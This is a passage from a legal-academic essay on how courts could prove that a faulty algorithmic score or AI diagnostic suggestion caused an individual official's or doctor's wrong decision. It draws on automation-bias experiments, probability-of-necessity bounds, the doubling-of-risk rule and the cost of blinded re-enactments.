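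The inquiry should still cover what the actual decision-maker would have done, because that person might have done more than the minimum. In *Robbins v London Borough of Bexley*, a 2013 case about tree roots that damaged a house, the Court of Appeal accepted that the trial judge could ask what the council would in fact have done if it had taken reasonable steps. The council lost its appeal even though the immediate cause of the damage was its failure to do something it had no obligation to do. Suppose a benefits official always phones claimants before stopping their payments, although no rule requires it. If the official would have opened the file, phoned the claimant and learned about the mix-up, the claimant should not lose merely because another competent official would have skipped the call.

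The standard helps much less when several answers are defensible. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. In *Bolitho*, the House of Lords added that a court can reject an opinion with no logical support, but expected this to happen very rarely. In *Sidney Conway v Yeovil District Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust & Anor* (2025), Mr Justice Turner restated both rules as the starting point for judging doctors.

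These rules could protect a thoughtless official in the case of the unexplained deposit. Perhaps some careful officials would stop the payments because of the deposit, while others would write to the claimant first. An official who stopped the payments after looking only at the score has then reached a result that a responsible group of colleagues would support. If that official would have done the same after reading the file, the claimant loses, however little thought went into the real decision. This will happen more often when officials have wider discretion, although wide discretion is also a common reason for having a human overseer.

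*The Bolam Test Lives On* criticises this deference. In most other cases, a judge who hears conflicting experts decides which to believe. If five of eight caseworkers said they would have kept paying, a judge free to weigh their evidence might find it more likely than not that a competent official would have done the same. Under *Bolitho*, the other three could be enough to defeat the claim. A simple count would not be reliable either, because eight witnesses chosen by the two sides are not a fair sample of the profession. A better reason for less deference is that the official who never opened the file did not exercise the professional judgement that the rule is meant to respect.

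There is also some doubt about who the competent overseers are. Doctors belong to an established profession with accepted practices, whereas Gaube and colleagues describe the roles in human oversight of AI as unclear and who is qualified to do it as still an open question. Experienced benefits officials can testify about deposits and payslips, but they may have no accepted practice for when to override a fraud score.

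### Why following a wrong output does not prove bias

English courts have met a similar problem in medical screening cases, where the right answer can be checked. In *Penney*, a case about cervical smear tests, everyone agreed that the screener had got the answer wrong. The law firm Anthony Gold recounts that the judge said the court had to decide whether the wrong answer was excusable. In *Brady*, a 2020 case about a missed diagnosis, the judge first found as a fact what the correct diagnosis was likely to have been, and then considered separately whether the doctors' assessments had been negligent, according to Clinical Negligence Blog's *Falling outside the principles of pure diagnosis cases* (2020).

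A court could treat the benefits decision the same way. It would first establish whose wages the software had counted, and then ask whether a competent official could have missed the mistake. Often one could have. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, point out that people who use a system's output often have no independent way to check it. They suggest giving users what philosophers call defeaters. One kind is evidence that the output is wrong, such as a payslip that contradicts the recorded income. Another is evidence that the system is unreliable in this particular case, such as a notice that the software has confused two people with the same name. An official who ignored either kind of evidence has much more to explain than one who had neither.

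Some errors are also hard to notice even for people who are trying. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which requiring physicians to make independent assessments did not improve their oversight. The researchers conclude that malfunctions may be difficult to detect. If over-reliance were the main reason physicians missed them, the requirement should have helped, although the result could also mean that the requirement is a weak remedy for over-reliance.

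The official's agreement with the system is stronger evidence of automation bias when the error was easy to catch. Suppose the payslips are at the front of the file, and careful officials would miss the error 10 times in 100 while over-reliant ones would miss it 90 times. An over-reliant official is then nine times as likely as a careful one to miss it, so the miss is useful evidence of automation bias, though not proof. If the payslips are not in the file and nothing else in it looks wrong, both kinds of official would miss the error almost every time, and a court learns almost nothing from this official's mistake.

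## What experiments on groups can prove about one decision

A court can use experiments to judge how likely a wrong score is to change an official's decision. Researchers show one group of professionals a faulty recommendation, show another group a correct one or none at all, and compare how often each group makes mistakes. These experiments can establish that faulty recommendations cause bad decisions in general, but they are much weaker evidence that one caused a particular bad decision. Simple arithmetic can show how much weaker.

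### How far faulty recommendations move decisions

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw those from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

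Participants deciding on their own tended to prefer women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also made participants less likely to choose Italians. Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The European Commission's own summary of the experiment (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

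However, the software had only a weak influence on participants. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. A weak influence can still reverse the direction of discrimination across the 5,724 choices participants made with the generic model, but nobody could say which of the rejected women would otherwise have got the job. The experiment doesn't have an error rate in the ordinary sense, because no single choice of a man over a woman counted as wrong.

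Recruiters can also correct a skewed tool. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal, scored shortlists for gender fairness, where a higher score is fairer. The algorithm's recommendations alone scored 0.699 at best. The candidates recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, close to the 0.813 for candidates recruiters found by manual search.

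In the three Dutch studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), which had 2,854 participants, people followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. The studies compared two sources of advice, so they provide little evidence of how people would have decided without any. A claimant who sues over a wrong score does not have to show that a colleague's wrong memo would have done less damage. The result matters more to someone who has to prove automation bias itself, because it suggests that people may defer to numbers in general, whether the numbers come from an algorithm or an expert.

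In the study about teachers' names, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found selective adherence, a greater readiness to follow advice that fits a stereotype. Gaudeul and colleagues later tested a similar idea and included a comparison group that had no advice. They report that participants followed the generic model more often when it matched their preferences, but that those preferences influenced choices to the same extent with and without the software. People who give every recommendation the same weight will still agree most often with the ones they already lean towards, so this pattern can occur even if they don't trust congenial advice more.

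Errors are easier to define in medicine. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced diagnoses, which the doctors saw only in consultations a computer had selected at random. The researchers could therefore check how often doctors made the same mistake as the assistant when its suggestion was hidden from them.

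When the software's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the doctor could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if not, after statistical adjustment. Doctors therefore often made the same error as the software without seeing its suggestion, presumably because the same misleading symptoms led to both errors. A claimant who could show only that the doctor's error matched the software's would have weak evidence that the software caused it.

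*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 of 30 with them.

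Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors gave the correct leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors with error-free recommendations.

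The error rates were 23.9% and 9.5%, and the first probably understates the effect because half of the cases behind it came with good advice. If doctors in that group did as well on those cases as the other group did, they were wrong in about 38% of the cases where the advice contained planted errors. The effect may also be understated because only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

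The family doctors' experiment compares faulty advice with no advice, while the trial in Pakistan compares faulty advice with correct advice. Correct advice usually helps, so the Pakistan comparison includes the loss of that help as well as the harm from faulty advice. That suits the claimant who sues over the other person's wages, but it would exaggerate the effect for one who objects to the agency scoring people at all.

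### Why two error rates do not settle one case

Suppose researchers run an experiment on the benefits decision, using a file where the right decision is to keep paying. They randomly give 100 officials the file with the wrong score and 100 others the same file with the correct one. Fifty officials who see the wrong score stop the payments, as do 30 who see the correct score. Leaving chance aside, the wrong score clearly does harm.

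The claimant's official also saw a wrong score and stopped the payments. With the correct score, this official might have kept paying, or might have stopped the payments anyway, as 30 in 100 did. The experiment cannot show which, because each official decided under only one condition. Adding more officials would make the two error rates more precise but would not show what any one official would have decided under the other condition.

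For a given file, there are four ways an official can respond. Some officials are wrong whichever score they see. Others are wrong only if they see the wrong score, so it misleads them. A wrong score may also put an official right, for example by looking so implausible that the official reads the whole file and finds an innocent explanation for the deposit. The remaining officials are right either way. Very different mixtures of these responses produce the same experimental result:

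| Always wrong | Misled by the wrong score | Put right by the wrong score | Always right | Wrong decisions that the wrong score caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| 15 | 35 | 15 | 35 | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 of 50 (100%) |

Each row describes 100 officials, of whom 50 would stop the payments after the wrong score and 30 after the correct one. The last column is the probability of necessity, the chance that an official who decided wrongly after a faulty recommendation would have decided correctly without it. It expresses the but-for question as a probability. The claimant would probably lose in the first row and certainly win in the last.

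### The bounds on the probability of necessity

Although the experiment does not determine the probability of necessity, it does limit it. Call the error rate after a faulty recommendation p1 and the error rate without it p0. If chance alone decides who receives the faulty recommendation, the probability of necessity is

- at least (p1 − p0) / p1, or zero if that is negative
- at most (1 − p0) / p1, or 1 if that is more than 1.

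In the example, p1 is 0.50 and p0 is 0.30. The lower bound is 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. The upper bound is 0.70 / 0.50, which is more than 1, so it is capped at 100%.

The formulas follow from counting. In every 100 officials, 20 more decide wrongly with the wrong score than with the correct one, so the wrong score must mislead at least 20, or 40% of the 50 who decide wrongly with it. The upper bound is 100%, because the wrong score can mislead any of the 70 officials who would have been right with the correct score, and only 50 decide wrongly.

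The computer scientists Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that their bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without stronger assumptions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes the method as a linear program. A computer searches all the mixtures of responses that fit the data and finds the ones that give the highest and lowest probability. In the example, these are the mixtures in the first and last rows of the table.

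An expert who tells a court that the probability is 40%, without qualification, has therefore assumed that every official who would decide wrongly with the correct score would also decide wrongly with the wrong one. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. If it holds, the lower bound is the exact probability. Otherwise, the lower bound remains valid but the true probability may be higher, as Tian and Pearl also showed.

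Accepting that faulty recommendations only ever do harm can hurt the claimant in litigation, even though it sounds like a concession to them. In the example, it fixes the probability at 40%, and the claimant loses. Evidence that wrong scores sometimes help people benefits the claimant, because the wrong score must then also have misled more officials than the difference between the error rates suggests.

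Researchers can examine whether faulty advice ever helps by asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and then gave a final answer. The system improved their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

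The published counts imply that the system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Before seeing its answer, the doctors were right in 48 of these and wrong in 44. After seeing it, they abandoned their correct answer in 17 of the 48. All 110 corrections in the study followed correct advice, so none of the 44 wrong answers became right, which fits monotonicity well.

The doctors gave 61 wrong answers after wrong advice, and in 17 of those cases, or 28%, they had been right before they saw the advice. The lower bound is also 28%, because wrong answers rose from 44 to 61 out of 92, and the increase of 17 is 28% of 61.

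Twenty-eight per cent may be too low for an official who sees the score first. Someone who has already committed to an answer has a reason to stick with it, and a score seen first can affect how the official reads everything else. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), who also answered alone first, lost only about 7% in accuracy after wrong advice. Wrong advice may also help people more often in work where an implausible output prompts an investigation, which these exam-style questions hardly allowed.

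### A worked example from family medicine

Suppose a patient is harmed because a family doctor adopted an AI assistant's wrong diagnosis. The patient's lawyer relies on the experiment by Cusacovich and colleagues, where p1 was 0.558 and p0 was 0.388. The probability that the assistant made the difference is then at least 0.170 / 0.558, or about 30%, and at most 0.612 / 0.558, which is capped at 100%. Because the lower bound is below 50%, the patient has not shown that the assistant probably made the difference.

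Even the 30% is uncertain because the experiment was small. The difference between 55.8% and 38.8% had a P value of 0.09, which means that if seeing the suggestion had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 9% of such experiments. The data are compatible with a lower bound anywhere from zero to roughly one half.

A P value of 0.09 does not mean a 91% chance that visible suggestions mislead doctors, still less a 91% chance that one misled this doctor, but it is easy to misread that way in court. *Too Many Probabilities* (Barnes, 2001) describes how lawyers new to statistics want to believe that science has the tougher standard, since it appears to allow only a 5% chance of error while the law allows 49%. On that reading, 0.09 fails the scientific test but easily passes the legal one. Even a tiny P value could come from an enormous experiment in which errors rose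 only from 50% to 51%, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity would then be only 2%.

The comparison is also flawed because the assistant based its suggestions on the live conversation, and seeing its prompts could change what doctors asked. The consultations in which the assistant made a mistake may therefore differ between the two conditions, even though a computer assigned the conditions at random. The cases were deliberately difficult as well. In ordinary practice, the doctor might rarely make such a mistake unaided, in which case p0 would be lower and the lower bound could be higher.

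### Choosing the right group

An official belongs to many groups at once, and experiments can give a different answer for each group. The brain scan experiment shows how much this matters. The error rates below count every reading in which someone rated a falsely marked scan as anything other than unremarkable.

| Readers | Errors without the false marking | Errors with it | Probability of necessity |
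|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 52% to 83% |
| Moderately experienced | 12 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 25% to 100% |
| Very experienced | 11 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 0% to 100% |

A claimant harmed by an inexperienced reader could argue that the false marking probably caused the error. The same experiment would not help a claimant harmed by a very experienced reader. For very experienced readers, the probability that the marking caused the error could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, even though the group's error rate did not change, because the markings could have misled some readers and corrected as many others. If no such offsetting occurred, the probability is exactly zero.

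Each row rests on only 30 readings, and other research is less reassuring about experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong, so their error rate roughly tripled. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Part of the gap must come from correct suggestions helping them. Still, a software company could not safely argue that a senior official is immune. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a wider review, reports only that experts were less susceptible to wrong advice.

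How a recommendation is presented can matter as much as who reads it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. When the AI system gave a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, the radiologists' answers matched it in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether any explanation given was correct. When it listed five possible diagnoses with reasons, they matched its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who thought a source supported the system's wrong answer abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support.

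A court should therefore ask for an experiment with similar people, a similar screen and a similar kind of error. The match cannot be exact, because no one else is like the official in every respect, and each detail added to the match leaves fewer observations. Each side will also look for the details that suit it. The agency will stress that the official had 20 years' experience, and the claimant will stress that the score came with a persuasive list of reasons.

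Whether the official chose to look at the score is particularly hard to account for. Suppose that in ordinary work 50 of 100 officials open the score for a certain kind of file and 50 do not. Of those who open it, 30 wrongly stop the payments, compared with 5 of those who don't. Opening the score appears to make an error six times as likely. For an official who opened the score and made an error, the lower bound on the probability that opening it caused the error would be (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.60, or 83%.

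That calculation is wrong if officials who find a file confusing are more likely to open the score. Suppose the agency removes the score from everyone's screen as an experiment, and 32 of 100 officials still stop the payments. The officials who never open the score account for 5 of these errors, so the other 27 come from the 50 who normally open it. With the score, those 50 made 30 errors. At least 3 of those 30 errors (10%) were therefore due to the score. At most 23 (77%) were, because only 23 of the 50 would have been right without it. The probability of necessity is therefore between 10% and 77%, so the 83% that the records suggested is impossible.

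Tian and Pearl do this kind of calculation by combining experimental data with data on what people do when left to choose. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) instead requires enough background information about the individual that how they came to be exposed reveals nothing more about how they would respond. An agency will seldom have that much information about an official. The paper also covers cases where nobody knows whether the exposure happened. The probability of causation must then be multiplied by the probability of exposure, given the known outcome. If there is an 80% chance that the official who stopped the payments had opened the score, a lower bound of 60% on the probability of causation falls to 48%.

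### Doubling the risk

The lower bound also explains a rule of thumb that courts developed for cases involving drugs, radiation and toxic chemicals. The bound (p1 − p0) / p1 equals 1 − p0/p1, which is more than one half only when p1 is more than twice p0. So if a faulty recommendation more than doubles the error rate, it more likely than not caused any given error that followed it, provided the person who made the error resembles those in the experiment.

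American courts have reasoned this way for decades. In *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 case about the swine flu vaccine and a nerve disorder, the court looked for a risk more than twice as high among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated. The case appears in *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a collection of cases on the legal blog Schachtman Law. The first edition of the American judges' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, quoted on the same blog, also gave a relative risk above 2.0 as the threshold. Defence lawyers quickly adopted this threshold as a minimum that claimants had to meet.

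Other courts treat the figure more cautiously. *Drywall Mud and Muddy Doctrine* (2015) cites a Vermont court that called it a "reasonable and helpful benchmark". Appeal courts overturned trial courts' doubling analyses in cases about radiation from Three Mile Island and the Hanford nuclear site. In England, the Court of Appeal adopted a doubling test in *Sienkiewicz*, an asbestos case, but the Supreme Court declined to apply it to the disease in question.

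The rule is hard to defend as a minimum requirement, because failing to double the risk does not show that causation is unlikely. If the error rate is 30% without the faulty recommendation and 50% with it, the probability of necessity lies between 40% and 100%, a range mostly above one half. An experiment can show that causation is unlikely only if the upper bound is below one half, which requires more than half of people to go wrong without the faulty recommendation. If the error rate rises from 80% to 90%, for example, the probability is between 11% and 22%.

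The rule also suits diseases better than human decisions. A disease that normally affects one person in 100,000 can easily become twice or ten times as common, but doctors who make a certain mistake 39% of the time without help cannot make it ten times as often. Even if all of them made the mistake after seeing a faulty suggestion, the lower bound would be only 61%. If people already make the mistake half the time, no experiment of this kind can raise the lower bound above one half. It is therefore harder to sue an agency over its software when its officials are already bad at reading files.

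The choice of comparison group can also decide whether a claim passes the test. In the trial in Pakistan, the error rate of 23.9% is two and a half times the 9.5% among doctors who had correct advice, which gives a lower bound of 60%. The family doctors' error rate with faulty advice was less than one and a half times their rate with no advice, so only the claim based on the Pakistan trial passes. That difference may have little to do with how much the faulty advice influenced the doctors, because only the trial in Pakistan gave the comparison group correct advice.

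Suppose 100 claimants wrongly lost their payments after wrong scores, in an agency where a wrong score never prevents an error. If the error rate is 50% with a wrong score and 30% without one, the wrong scores caused 40 of the 100 losses. A court that applies the doubling rule to each claim will reject all 100, because there is only a 40% chance that the score caused any given loss. If the error rate with a wrong score were 65% and the rate without one were still 30%, the scores would have caused about 54 of the losses. All 100 claimants would then win, including the 46 or so who would have lost their payments anyway.

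The result is a threshold at 60%. A software company whose wrong scores raise the error rate from 30% to 59% pays nothing, however many people it harms, but at 61% it pays for everyone. Unless the law allows damages in proportion to the probability, the company will pay either too little or too much for the harm it did. If it pays too little, it has little financial reason to correct its wage records.

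### The objection to bare statistics

Some lawyers would reject a claim supported only by the figure, even if the figure were well above one half. All 100 claimants with the 65% error rate can put the same evidence before the court, including the 46 for whom the score made no difference. The evidence is therefore insensitive to whether the score changed the decision in a particular case. A note in which the official wrote "score too high, no need to check the payslips" is different, because an official who had stopped the payments because of the deposit would have been unlikely to write it.

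If the experiment alone decided these claims, the agency would also have less reason to insist on careful work in any individual case, because an official who read every page would expose it to the same liability as one who read none.

These objections are weaker than they look. Evidence about an individual also relies on generalisations. A log showing that the official had the file open for ten seconds suggests over-reliance only because people generally cannot read a file in ten seconds. The court still infers what one person did from what similar people usually do, though it has a much more specific description of the person. If the court rejects the statistics, all 54 claimants with good claims lose, often because the agency kept no record that could have helped them. The problem of incentives largely disappears if the agency can rebut the figure by proving that this official read the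 file.

The better objection is that experiments rarely study the right people. Estimates of 11%, 40% and 60% for the effect of wrong advice can all be correct, depending on who received the advice and what the researchers compared it with. Someone has to explain to the court why one of these figures applies to a benefits official with this file and this screen. Laux and Ruschemeier think that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that automation bias occurred, or that a particular oversight arrangement is prone to it. An expert can say how closely an experiment resembles the official's work and whether the differences are likely to make the effect larger or smaller. But most of what experts know about automation bias comes from the same experiments on groups, so an expert with no other evidence should give the court a range and be ready to say that it includes 50%.

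## Re-enacting the decision without the faulty recommendation

An expert might give the court a narrower range by running an experiment on the claimant's own file, using officials from the same agency and a copy of the same screen. Laux and Ruschemeier call such re-enactments "likely prohibitively costly and time-consuming", but give no figures. The best way to check their claim is to design a re-enactment for the benefits case and estimate its cost.

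### Rebuilding the decision

The investigators would first need the file and the screen as they were on the day the official stopped the payments, without the claimant's later letter of complaint. A screenshot may be enough to reproduce the wrong score. The correct score is harder to obtain, because someone has to run the same version of the software on corrected data. If the company has replaced that version and kept no copy, a newer one may give a different score for reasons unrelated to the wages.

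The investigators then recruit officials who do the same job and have never heard of the case. Officials from another office of the same agency would be best, because they have used the software for months and formed their own opinion of it.

A computer assigns each official at random to see either the wrong score or the correct one. Comparing the two groups' decisions is enough for a claimant who sues over the wrong score. An enforcer who has to prove automation bias itself needs a third group, perhaps officials who see the wrong score only after reading the file and writing down a provisional decision. They would be a rough substitute for officials without automation bias.

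### Hiding the disputed case

Officials who receive a single file and know they are being watched will probably read all of it, so investigators have to hide the claimant's file among ordinary ones. Radiologists have the most experience with this, because a scan from a lawsuit still exists and other radiologists can reread it.

In *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010) sent 31 radiologists a CT scan from a settled malpractice case, along with five other scans. Yee (2010) reports in *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony* that the radiologists believed they were in a study of individual performance. Four experts for the patient had identified three injuries that the original radiologist had missed: two fractures and a one-millimetre widening of joints in the spine. The lawsuit rested on the widening, which none of the 31 radiologists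 saw. Nineteen found one of the fractures, and nobody found the other.

Semelka and colleagues also included a similar trauma case that had never led to a lawsuit. Thirty of the 31 radiologists identified everything in it, according to the Spokane Journal of Business in *Study questions use of paid experts in malpractice cases*, so careless reading probably doesn't explain the result. But the panel was small. If 9% of all radiologists would have spotted the widened joints, everyone on a panel of 31 would still miss them about one time in 20.

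Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who writes about malpractice, told Yee that it was "impractical and naive" to expect courts to work this way, because a jury hears one expert from each side. Litigants have since used a version of the method. Robinson and Mehta (2021) report in *Bias in Radiology Litigation* that blinded rereading has been used in more than 130 American lawsuits, on behalf of both patients and doctors. They run the company that sells the service, so their view that lawyers find it reliable deserves some caution.

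Robinson and Mehta describe three ways to re-enact a decision. The most realistic is to disguise the old scan as a new one and slip it into an expert's daily work. This is difficult because hospital security rules generally forbid false patient records, and because someone must pretend to be the referring doctor if the expert phones with a question. A benefits agency would face similar problems, since an official might phone the claimant, or the system might send a letter stopping a real person's payments.

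In the other two versions, an intermediary puts the scan in a small set and tells the expert that at least one scan in the set is the subject of litigation. The expert either interprets every scan from scratch or reads each one alongside the original report and judges whether that report was good enough. These versions are much easier to arrange, and the warning encourages the expert to consider each scan carefully. In a re-enactment of automation bias, the warning would be a serious flaw, because officials who know that one of the files led to a lawsuit will look for mistakes in all of them, and the inattention that the investigators want to measure may disappear.

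Research on breast cancer screening shows that what reviewers know about a review can substantially affect their judgments. In *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006) slipped old mammograms from women whose cancer had appeared between two screenings into radiologists' daily work, at most one a day. The reviewers classified 3 of 21 cancers as missed at the earlier screening, compared with 6 of 21 when reviewers knew they were taking part in a special review. The sample was very small, but *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), a Norwegian study of 231 such cancers, found a similar difference. Radiologists working individually classified 19.9% as missed in a blinded review and 35.9% in an informed one.

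Even a well-disguised test can make people more attentive. *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms* describes an attempt to copy routine screening conditions. The researchers suspect that radiologists still paid extra attention, partly because so many difficult cases appeared together and the form looked slightly different. The disputed benefits file should therefore be one of perhaps two dozen files, most of them routine and correctly scored.

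### Restoring the time pressure

The official may have had a long queue and 15 minutes for each file. If participants in the re-enactment have an hour, many will find the payslips whichever score they see, and the score will appear to have had little effect.

An accident investigation shows how such a detail can change the answer. In January 2009, a US Airways plane hit a flock of geese after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined whether he could have reached a runway instead in its 2010 accident report. In April 2009, investigators and pilots spent three days at the Airbus training centre in Toulouse, using simulators programmed with the wind, temperature and weight of the accident flight.

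The pilots made 20 attempts to reach an airport from a point just before the engines failed, and the investigators discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. In 8 of the remaining 15, the pilot turned immediately and landed safely. But those pilots knew from a full briefing what was about to happen. The real crew had to recognise the bird strike, work out how much thrust they had lost and decide what to do. The investigators allowed 35 seconds for this in one further attempt, and the attempt failed.

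A single failed attempt would be weak evidence on its own, since nearly half of the immediate turns also failed. But the flight data make the result credible. The plane peaked at about 3,060 feet and was down to about 1,650 feet 40 seconds later, so waiting used up much of the height a pilot needed to glide back. The NTSB, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, concluded that landing on the river "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". CBS News still ran a headline saying the captain could have made it back to LaGuardia, although the article explained that the river was the better choice.

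Anyone re-enacting the benefits decision could make a similar mistake by telling officials about the name mix-up or giving them a quiet afternoon with the file. The officials' decisions would then show what someone who knew where to look could have done.

### How many officials it takes and what they cost

The number of officials depends on how large a difference the investigators expect. Suppose they think that 30% of officials would stop the payments after seeing the correct score and 50% after seeing the wrong one. They want an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. They also accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if the score has no effect. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

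n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1))]² / (p1 − p0)²

Here p0 is 0.30, p1 is 0.50 and p̄ is their average, 0.40. The numerator is about 3.72 and the denominator is 0.04, so each group needs 93 officials, or 186 in all. Detecting a smaller difference requires many more officials. If the wrong score raised the share only from 30% to 40%, the investigators would need about 356 in each group.

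The cost estimates below assume €40 an hour for officials and €100 an hour for programmers, psychologists and statisticians. In the one-day version, each official spends 15 minutes on each of 24 files, plus an hour and a half on instructions and breaks. The specialists spend 700 hours rebuilding the software, preparing the files and analysing the results. The half-day version has only ten files and assumes that the old software still runs. The ten-day version lets officials who are new to the software get used to it first.

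| Version | Officials' time | Specialists' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 651 hours, €26,040 | 150 hours, €15,000 | €41,040 |
| One day | 1,395 hours, €55,800 | 700 hours, €70,000 | €125,800 |
| Ten days | 13,950 hours, €558,000 | 700 hours, €70,000 | €628,000 |

If the claimant lost three months of payments at €900 a month, the claim is worth €2,700, and the one-day version would cost about 47 times that. If 100 people with identical claims shared the bill, each would still pay nearly half of what they hoped to recover. Laux and Ruschemeier are clearly right about a case like this.

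They are less obviously right about larger cases. A patient who needs lifelong care after a missed diagnosis might claim €2 million, and €125,800 is about 6% of that. It is less than 1% of the €15 million maximum fine under the AI Act, although an authority that expects to impose a €50,000 fine would be unlikely to spend more than twice that on one piece of evidence. Some panels also cost less. Semelka and colleagues paid their 31 radiologists $100 each, or $3,100 in total. That was probably too little for real litigation, since only 10 of the 31 considered $100 adequate payment for a court-ordered reading.

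Delay may be as much of an obstacle as cost. The simulator trials took place three months after the Hudson landing, but Airbus already had the simulators and took part in the trials. A claimant would need the agency to release its officials and the vendor to provide an old version of its software, and neither has much reason to act quickly.

More fundamentally, even if a re-enactment with 186 officials produced exactly the expected results, 30% and 50%, the probability of necessity could still lie anywhere between 40% and 100%. The investigators would then have spent €125,800 without showing that the score probably changed this decision.

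A re-enactment is more useful, and needs far fewer people, when the effect is very large. If 80% of officials stopped the payments after the wrong score and only 20% after the correct one, the formula would give a sample size of about ten per group, although it is unreliable for groups that small. The lower bound on the probability of necessity would be 75%. Investigators could therefore sensibly start with a small panel and add officials only if the early results were inconclusive, as long as they fixed the stopping rule in advance. Otherwise, they could keep adding officials until the results happened to favor their side. A small panel would save less than it might seem, because the specialists would still have to rebuild the software and the file.

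An authority that wants to test an oversight arrangement, rather than one decision, can also save money by giving each official five files with wrong or corrected scores instead of one. Five decisions by one person are less informative than five decisions by different people, because someone who trusts one score is likely to trust the next. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the authority needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many decisions, or about 335, but 67 officials can make them instead of 186. This is little help to an individual claimant, because four of the five files belong to other people.

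### What the investigators cannot restore

However well funded, a re-enactment cannot make the original official forget that the claimant turned out to be innocent and fell behind on the rent. Robinson and Mehta compare the problem to a picture puzzle whose hidden figure is hard to find the first time but easy to find afterwards. An official who already knows about the other person's wages will notice them immediately.

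New participants avoid this problem if they know nothing of the case, but the judge who interprets their results does not. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Berlin's observation that jurors find it hard to forgive a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality that even they can see once someone has pointed it out. A blinded panel is valuable partly because it can correct the impression that the mistake was obvious. If half of the officials who see the correct score also overlook the payslips, the mistake was easier to make than it now appears.

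The participants' decisions also have no consequences. Nobody loses money if they stop the payments, and no manager complains if they work slowly. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, which were mixed with others. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic, and their results there had varied less between radiologists.

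More encouragingly, *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists* cites earlier work that found considerable agreement between radiologists' results on one test set and audits of their clinical work. Random assignment also helps because the artificial setting affects both groups, but it does not solve the problem if the setting changes how people respond to the score. Officials with nothing at stake might accept scores more readily to finish sooner, or they might check them more because they suspect a test. Without data from real work, we cannot tell which tendency is stronger.

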